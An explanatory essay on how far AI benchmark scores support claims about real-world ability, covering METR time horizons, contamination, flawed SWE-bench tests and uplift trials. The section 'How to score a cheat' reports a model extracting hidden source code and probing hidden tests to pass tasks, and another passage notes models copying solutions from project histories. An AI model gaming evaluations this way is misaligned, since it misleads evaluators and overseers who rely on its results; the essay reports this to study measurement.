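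The S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of size, probably broke up the dominant factor. Kearns presents the change as the removal of a stand-in for size, but the thesis also reports a version with the curve and no information about size, which split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The three main new factors also still follow size closely. Size accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of their variation, compared with 47% for the old dominant factor.

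There is better evidence that the scores reflect more than model size. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns predicted results on a task left out of the analysis, the average error was 3.56 using size alone and 1.16 using the structured model. A rival method that extracts abilities without allowing for measurement error had an average error of 1.47, which was not significantly different from the structured model's (p = 0.64).

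The sample may also contain less information than its size suggests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and cut them to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. If many of the 4,395 models are variants of the same few, they form clusters, as the faults from one program do.

### When every answer is right

None of these methods works well when a model passes every item. The standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty. Item response theory gives no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits the answers better.

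*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses transcripts, the records of how a model reached its answers, to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder items. The experiment included only transcripts that ended in a correct answer, on items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. Having a language model compare transcripts in pairs worked best. Its average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a guess that every new model had the average ability of the older ones.

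The method is less reliable when new kinds of models appear. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that simple guess in four of ten periods. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025.

### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a measure of ability in units that most people can understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would take, however long the model takes. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The chance of success on a task of length t is:

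> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is item response theory with two changes. An item's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a human takes, so it doesn't depend on how other models did, and the slope β is a property of the model being tested rather than the item. The model's ability is the logarithm of the horizon h.

On the original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers determine the whole curve:

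1. At 27 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, so (27 / 289)^β = 0.25.
2. Taking logarithms gives β = ln 0.25 / ln(27 / 289) ≈ 0.585.
3. For a one-hour task, (60 / 289)^0.585 ≈ 0.40.
4. The predicted chance of success is 1 / 1.40, or about 71%.

With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length.

The 71% is an average over tasks, so it may be a poor guide to any particular one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average also depends on the kind of task. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

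The curve gives strange results at the extremes. For example, Opus 4.5's curve implies that the model is 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. This is partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to accommodate those failures. METR (2026) found that a mistake in its fitting procedure, corrected in March 2026, had also made all the curves too shallow. A curve that is too shallow usually makes the 80% horizon too short and a strong model's 50% horizon too long.

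Better results on short tasks can therefore lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR replaced every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the procedure could now fit a steeper curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because this removed a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model had done very well.

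Predictions for tasks of moderate length depend less on the choice of curve. METR found that other reasonable curves could shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. If both changes applied to the figures for Opus 4.5, its predicted success rate on a one-hour task would rise only from 71% to about 78%. The horizons of the strongest models are much less certain, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

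### How to score a cheat

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a question that no choice of curve could settle. When METR (2026) tested it, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

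| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, which underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though finding a way into the hidden tests also takes skill. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard them, since the output was not directed at the task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model, so the interval became very wide.

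The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not from the choice of scoring rule. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, and based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

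## The assumptions between a benchmark score and a claim about use

Like METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, every claim that goes beyond a score rests on assumptions of some kind. The test theorist Michael Kane developed an approach called argument-based validity, in which whoever makes the claim has to state those assumptions and give evidence for them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning and write its structure as:

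> M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A is the set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. If the measurement is right and all the assumptions hold, the conclusion follows. For the invented firm, M is "the model repaired 400 of these 500 faults" and I is "the model can maintain our code".

Kane treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, whereas Borsboom treats it as a property of the test. In Kane's view, the same GPQA score can support a claim about multiple-choice science questions without supporting one about general reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, because Borsboom's concerns what must exist for a test to measure something, while Kane's concerns how people can justify their conclusions.

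The procedure has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion precisely.
2. List assumptions that, together with the score, would make it follow.
3. Collect evidence for and against each assumption.
4. Narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence, and go through the steps again.

### Four inferences

Getting from a score to a decision usually takes four inferences, each with its own conditions:

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
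|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other benchmarks for the task | Performance is similar on related problems and data; the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It performs this well at the task itself | The test problem captures what is essential to the task; the data cover its range; the metric reflects success |
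| Decision | Someone should act on the result | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

Generalisation is the firm's inference from the model's score on the 500 faults to its likely score on other faults collected in the same way. The inference can be wrong because of sampling error or because the model saw the 500 faults in training.

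The firm extrapolates when it uses the score to draw conclusions about faults in other languages, or in older and larger programs. It also extrapolates when it draws conclusions about success scored in another way, such as by engineers' time saved. The share of faults repaired need not equal the share of time saved, but a firm that cares about time needs the first to be informative about the second.

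Conceptualisation depends more on argument than on data. Even if a model scored 80% on ten different benchmarks of fault repair, the firm would still have to ask whether repairing a clearly described fault is the essential part of maintenance. The benchmarks' agreement doesn't help answer that question if none of them tests whether a model avoids changing things it should leave alone.

A decision depends on consequences as well as on a correct interpretation of the score. A bad repair in the billing system might cost more than a hundred good repairs elsewhere save. The model might handle fault reports well in English but badly in Polish, so some customers would wait longer. Engineers who stop reading the code may lose the ability to check the model's work. Governments face such decisions too. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for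 classifying models by systemic risk, and a higher classification brings more obligations.

Freiesleben and Zezulka present the conditions as sufficient but not necessary. The firm's conclusion could be true even if a condition fails, but the firm would need another reason to believe it.

### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues cover much of the same ground with five types of validity from psychology:

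- Content validity means that the items cover all the cases that matter. Bean and colleagues give a counterexample from the AIME, which forbids calculators. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.
- Criterion validity means that scores agree with a standard that testers already trust. The standard can be another test taken under the same conditions or a later outcome, such as performance at work.
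- Construct validity means that the test measures the whole construct and nothing else. Scores should agree with other measures of the same construct and differ from measures of other constructs.
- External validity means that the finding holds in other settings.
- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test. If developers concentrate on Olympiad problems, for example, they may neglect other kinds of reasoning.

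Extrapolation depends mostly on external and criterion validity, conceptualisation on content and construct validity, and decisions on consequential validity. Generalisation has no validity type of its own, and Salaudeen and colleagues discuss tests on new data from the same source under content validity. Their list helps find weaknesses in a test, while Kane's approach makes it easier to see which weaknesses matter for a particular claim. If the firm only wants to know how the model does on a certain set of faults, it can measure that directly and hardly needs construct validity.

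Rating validity takes judgement too. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the construct, content and external validity of 19 studies of properties that might let AI systems escape human control. Three team members rated each study, and the majority rating stood. No study was rated high on external validity, and a realistic test of the most dangerous properties might itself be irresponsible. The verdict on the evidence that models have situational awareness, which includes knowledge of themselves, ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strict the raters were.

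### ImageNet: rank and level

ImageNet provides years of evidence on how these inferences work. In its best-known challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers treated this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what would have to be true for that conclusion to be correct.

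Researchers had reused the same test images for years, so they might gradually have chosen methods that happened to suit those images. To check, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were collected. Tuning to the old images probably does not explain it. The designers of newer models had more results to learn from, so tuning should have affected those models at least as much as older ones, but the more accurate recent models lost less. If Recht and colleagues are right, the original scores were a fair guide to images from exactly the same source, but even a careful imitation of that source was different enough to lower the scores.

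Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found that the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. Scores also fell sharply on sets of images that differed more from ImageNet, but the rankings stayed stable. ImageNet results therefore support the claim that one model classifies images better than another much more strongly than they support a claim like "this model makes errors 3.57% of the time".

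Conceptualisation is less secure. About 20% of the images could reasonably have more than one label, but ImageNet gives each only one. The scoring rule partly makes up for this by accepting an answer if the official label is among the model's five guesses, but a model then gets full marks even if the other four are unrelated to the image. When experts supplied several labels for each image, the gains from one model to the next shrank. So even when the ranking of models is stable, it can be unclear how much better the leading model is.

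A model's rank is not always more reliable than its absolute score. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, using survey data from more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. When researchers resampled the test data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. The results reliably showed that every model predicted poorly, but not which model was best.

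ImageNet's rankings may also have been stable because its entrants shared a training set, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and rarely publish it. If one developer's data include the test items and another's do not, even the ranking can be wrong.

### Answers seen in advance

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test items, their answers or close copies of them. Bean and colleagues warn that this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because they train models on so much public text. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its bugs and fixes come from 12 public Python projects.

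OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, GPT-5 prompted the three models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure its prompts had not revealed too much.

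This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. It does not show how much that raised their scores, but one example suggests how it could have. The tests for a fault in Django, a tool for building websites, require a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had not been trained on Django's history could have written a good repair and still failed the tests. The invented firm's code is private, so GPT-5.2 would not have this advantage there.

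Answers can leak during testing as well as through training. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Keeping the test set secret would not prevent this if the testing environment still contained the answers.

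Outsiders may also be unable to check who had access to a test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts how OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. The two organizations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced o3, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI did train on them, but anyone relying on the score was trusting OpenAI to keep an agreement they didn't know about.

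Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and marking public ones with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers filter test data out of training. Testers can also write new items of the same kind. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, scores fell significantly. Contamination is a likely explanation, but the new items may also differ in other ways, as in the ImageNet case.

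### Good repairs that fail and bad ones that pass

Contamination usually raises scores, but faulty scoring can raise or lower them. In the same investigation, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that required details a correct repair did not need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

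The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 it did not cover may contain more. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5. A model could still score higher, because it can sometimes guess or remember what a test requires. Choosing problems that o3 struggled with also made it hard to find tests with the opposite flaw, which accept incorrect fixes.

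OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of those tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number broken at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed, and OpenAI competes with the other companies that these benchmarks rank, so an independent audit of the full set would be useful.

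This time, the reviewers also found tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Engineers named this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. That leaves about 180 tasks that the engineers considered broken mainly for other reasons, such as excessively strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75%. But the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least 36 of them. Some of those passes may reflect skill at inferring unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and others may reflect memory.

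Errors in the two directions can balance out in the score and still matter to the firm. Suppose strict tests wrongly rejected 40 of the model's repairs and weak tests wrongly accepted another 40. The score and the true success rate would both be 80%, but 10% of the repairs that passed would be bad. A firm that installed every repair that passed similar tests would install bad ones too.

### Benchmarks for things nobody has defined

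Sound scoring cannot make up for a failure to settle what a test should measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the background concept, which includes all the meanings people give it; the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition; the measurement instrument; and the resulting measurements. They think people who test AI often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without first defining the concept explicitly.

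The firm's managers, engineers and customers may mean different things by "maintenance". If they agree that it means repairing reported faults within a week, without causing new ones, in code that another engineer can follow, they can see that the benchmark covers part of the first requirement and does not measure readability.

In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see which meaning the paper uses. Of all the papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

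The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately. The broad finding would hold even if the percentages were off by a few points.

GSM8K's creators said that its problems require reading comprehension and logical reasoning as well as arithmetic. A model could therefore fail by misreading a question, which has little to do with its ability to reason. Bean and colleagues reasonably judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics questions, and want its creators to explain how far it supports claims about logical reasoning more broadly.

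### How doubt accumulates

Even if each assumption is probably true, they may not all be true. Suppose the firm's conclusion needs one assumption for each of the four inferences, and the firm is 90% confident in each assumption. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

They may not be independent. In the worst case, no two of them ever fail together, so the four 10% chances of failure add up to 40% and all four hold 60% of the time. In the best case, they always fail together and all four hold 90% of the time. In general:

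> 1 − (sum of the chances of failure) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ probability of the least likely assumption

The firm's original conclusion relied on eight assumptions. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 43% if they are independent, and could be as low as 20% if they are not.

*Measurement Without Validity* uses similar arithmetic for tests of AI agents. If a test loses 30% of its validity from generated tasks, 20% from simulated users and 25% from automated judging, it keeps 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The paper presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem. If 70%, 80% and 75% were the probabilities that each of three assumptions holds, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 25% to 70%, depending on how the assumptions are related.

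The 66% chance that all the assumptions hold is the support this argument gives the conclusion. It does not imply a 34% chance that the conclusion is false, because the model might be good at maintenance even if the benchmark is a poor test of it. The 90% figures are judgements, and nobody has the frequencies needed to calculate them.

The arithmetic is still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose three independent assumptions are each 95% likely to hold and a fourth is 50% likely, which gives a 43% chance that all four hold. Raising the first three to 99% would increase that chance only to 49%, while raising the fourth to 80% would increase it to 69%. The firm would gain little from a larger benchmark if its main doubt is whether the benchmark's faults resemble its own.

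### Narrowing the claim

One objection is that nobody can check all these assumptions. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves consider a tailored test for every claim infeasible, and most users of a benchmark did not help build it and often cannot find the information they would need. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so there was no second report to compare.

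People can make a smaller claim instead of checking every assumption behind a large one. Researchers who use ImageNet to track progress can make claims about rankings but not error rates. The firm could replace "the model can maintain our code" with "the model can often repair clearly described faults in public Python projects". It would still have to consider contamination and bad tests, but no longer whether fault repair is a good proxy for maintenance.

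The firm can also change how it uses the model, for example by limiting it to suggesting repairs and having an engineer review each one. The firm then no longer has to assume that the automated tests will catch every bad repair, but it does have to assume that the engineers will catch most of them.

This reply works only if the smaller claim is still useful. "The model passed 400 of these 500 items" requires hardly any assumptions, but it gives the firm little reason to buy anything. If the firm needs to know whether the model can take over maintenance, it will need evidence from its own code, because more careful wording can't answer that question.

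## How well test scores have predicted real work

Until the invented firm has evidence from its own code, it can look at what happened when others used high-scoring models for real work. The best evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. A randomised controlled trial assigns access to the system at random, so that enthusiasts and experts do not end up mostly in one group. Trials can still mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may secretly use a model, that developers may update the model partway through, and that fluent, wordy output can raise scores without making anyone more capable.

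When a model does well on a test and badly in use, the test's tasks may have been tidier than the real work. The grader may have accepted answers that an employer would reject. The people using the model may have failed to get its best answers out of it, or to recognise them. Because trials take months to run and publish, the trial results may also concern models that hardly anyone still uses. Few studies change only one of these factors at a time, so most can't separate the explanations.

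### Experienced developers with early-2025 tools

In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR wanted to know what such models did for people at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe its trial of 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured the change in average time:

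> S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Over 246 tasks of about two hours each, allowing AI made the developers take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their times by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced them by 20%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

A benchmark score leaves out the time that people spend on a model's failures. Suppose a developer needs T minutes to fix a fault alone, and trying the model first costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking. If the model succeeds with probability p, and the developer starts again when it fails, the expected time is c + (1 − p)T. This is shorter than T only if:

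> c < pT

If the model has a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5), a developer who would need an hour alone saves time on average only if the attempt takes less than 30 minutes. For a colleague who doesn't know the code and would need three hours, the limit is 90 minutes. The same model can therefore slow down the developer and speed up the colleague.

METR examined 21 possible causes of the developers' slowdown when using AI and found support for five, though it had too little data to be sure of any single one. The developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their projects averaged over 1.1 million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow. The fifth cause was over-optimism about the AI, which presumably kept developers using it when they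 would have been faster alone.

SWE-bench Verified and the trial both used problems from large, established projects, so project size does not explain why a good score on the benchmark went with a slowdown in the trial. The trial differed more in its standard of comparison, which was an expert's own speed at producing work that had to satisfy another reviewer. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might speed up work substantially on small new projects or on code the developer doesn't know. Peng and colleagues had earlier found developers 56% faster with AI, but their task was to write a basic web server, and the models had probably seen many of those in training.

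The trial also gives reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. METR (2026) still surveys AI users because surveys are cheap and can address questions that trials can't, but it treats the answers as a flawed complement to other evidence.

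### Newer tools and missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time that tasks took when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
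| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The intervals for the original developers barely overlap, which is decent evidence that something changed for them. The tools had improved, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the developers had become choosier about their tasks. Both later intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thinks the new figures probably understate the speed-up. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If a developer had ten two-hour tasks and AI cut three of them to half an hour each but didn't speed up the rest, the whole list would take 15.5 hours instead of 20, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer submitted only the other seven, the trial would show no saving. People who refused to give up AI for half their work did not join the trial. Some of those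 who did join worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back large open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the 19% slowdown applies to the tasks developers were willing to submit, and that AI's effect on their whole workload may have been more favorable.

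The invented firm could run a trial like this on its own code, and it would have an advantage over METR because it decides which faults go in. The trial would be slow, though, because a precise result takes many tasks. METR's 246 tasks produced a confidence interval 37 points wide, and halving that width would take about four times as many tasks, or roughly 1,000.

### The same patches under two graders

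A trial of people at work changes many things at once, but METR (2026) isolated the effect of the grader. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches, and METR did not tell them which were which. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it, meaning add it to the project's official code.

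Reviewers do not always agree. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. On this scale, the models' merge scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

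Tidy tasks and clumsy users cannot explain this gap, because both graders judged the same patches. METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
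| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons are rough because the benchmark's problems vary little in length. The same model came top in both the tests and the maintainers' verdicts, and the same model came bottom in both. But GPT-5, which was second in the tests, was level with the weakest model in the maintainers' verdicts. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code. The test scores would not have shown this to a buyer comparing GPT-5 with Opus 4.

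The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke something else or did not fix the fault. The difference would matter to the invented firm because an engineer can tidy bad style in a few minutes, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault may go straight to customers.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors revise their patches after review. A prompt that explained a project's conventions would probably have made some of the models' patches acceptable. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and most of its improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality. METR found weak evidence that the gap between the graders was growing by about 10 points a year, but this growth was not significant among only the models that were state of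 the art when released.

The tests rarely failed a patch that maintainers would have merged. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they found a patch worth merging on only one of those problems. METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests much more often among problems that its own model kept failing, so it remains uncertain how often the tests fail good patches across the whole benchmark.

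### From written code to released software

Even a patch that deserves merging is only an early step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the cumulative effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

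| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The tools were not assigned at random, so some developers may have adopted them just as they were about to get busier. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to tools without AI. They also compared the two groups' activity before adoption and found no diverging trends.

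They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for simplicity, the relation would be:

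> y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here x is the material that arrives at the stage, h is the human effort spent there, and y is the output. All three start at 1. If AI doubles x and h stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI makes x unlimited, output rises by only 26%, because the reviewer still has the same number of hours.

Inflated measures of output may explain part of the pattern. Becker and colleagues had pointed out that AI can raise the number of lines and commits without any more work getting done, by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces. Seventeen times as many lines is surely not seventeen times as much useful work. If the early measures are inflated in this way, the real gain was smaller than 180%, and the bottlenecks are less severe than they look. Demirer and colleagues cannot settle this because they have no direct measure of software quality. Either explanation gives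 the firm a reason not to use the number of merged repairs as its measure of productivity.

They also studied four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, with a sharp acceleration in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may include much of what the invented firm maintains.

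The 30% rise in releases is still a gain, whereas developers in METR's first trial got slower. These results are compatible because the studies covered different tools and developers. Demirer and colleagues studied tools up to 2026 and people who chose to adopt them, and found larger effects among less active developers. METR's trial tested early-2025 tools with experts working on their own code.

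### Patients who had the right answer on the screen

Medical advice is harder for users to check than code, which many can at least run to see whether it works. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

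The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when talking with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important symptoms, and the participant added them later in only 7 of those 16. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

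Participants often left the right condition out of their final answer even when it had come up in the conversation. With each of the three models, at most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition listed one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. The participants' final lists were right 39% of the time, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

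The failure was therefore mostly one of communication, with problems on both sides. The models' own limits mattered more in choosing what to do. They chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases when working alone. People using them did so in at most 44.2% of cases, no better or worse than the control group. Experts have trouble using the models too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

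The usual tests would have given little warning. On 236 medical licensing exam questions chosen to match the scenarios, the models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people, and their results across the ten scenarios were unrelated to real people's results. They also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

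The participants were not ill, and they were paid £2.25. A frightened patient might try harder or think less clearly, and would have no written scenario to copy into the chat. The conversations also date from August to October 2024, and a newer model might ask better questions before answering. That could close much of the gap even if the model knew no more medicine, and exam scores would not reflect the improvement.

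### Novices in a laboratory

People who use a language model for laboratory biology must handle equipment as well as converse with the model. Models had outscored experts on written tests about laboratory methods, which raised the fear that models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models gave novices such help, using proxy tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

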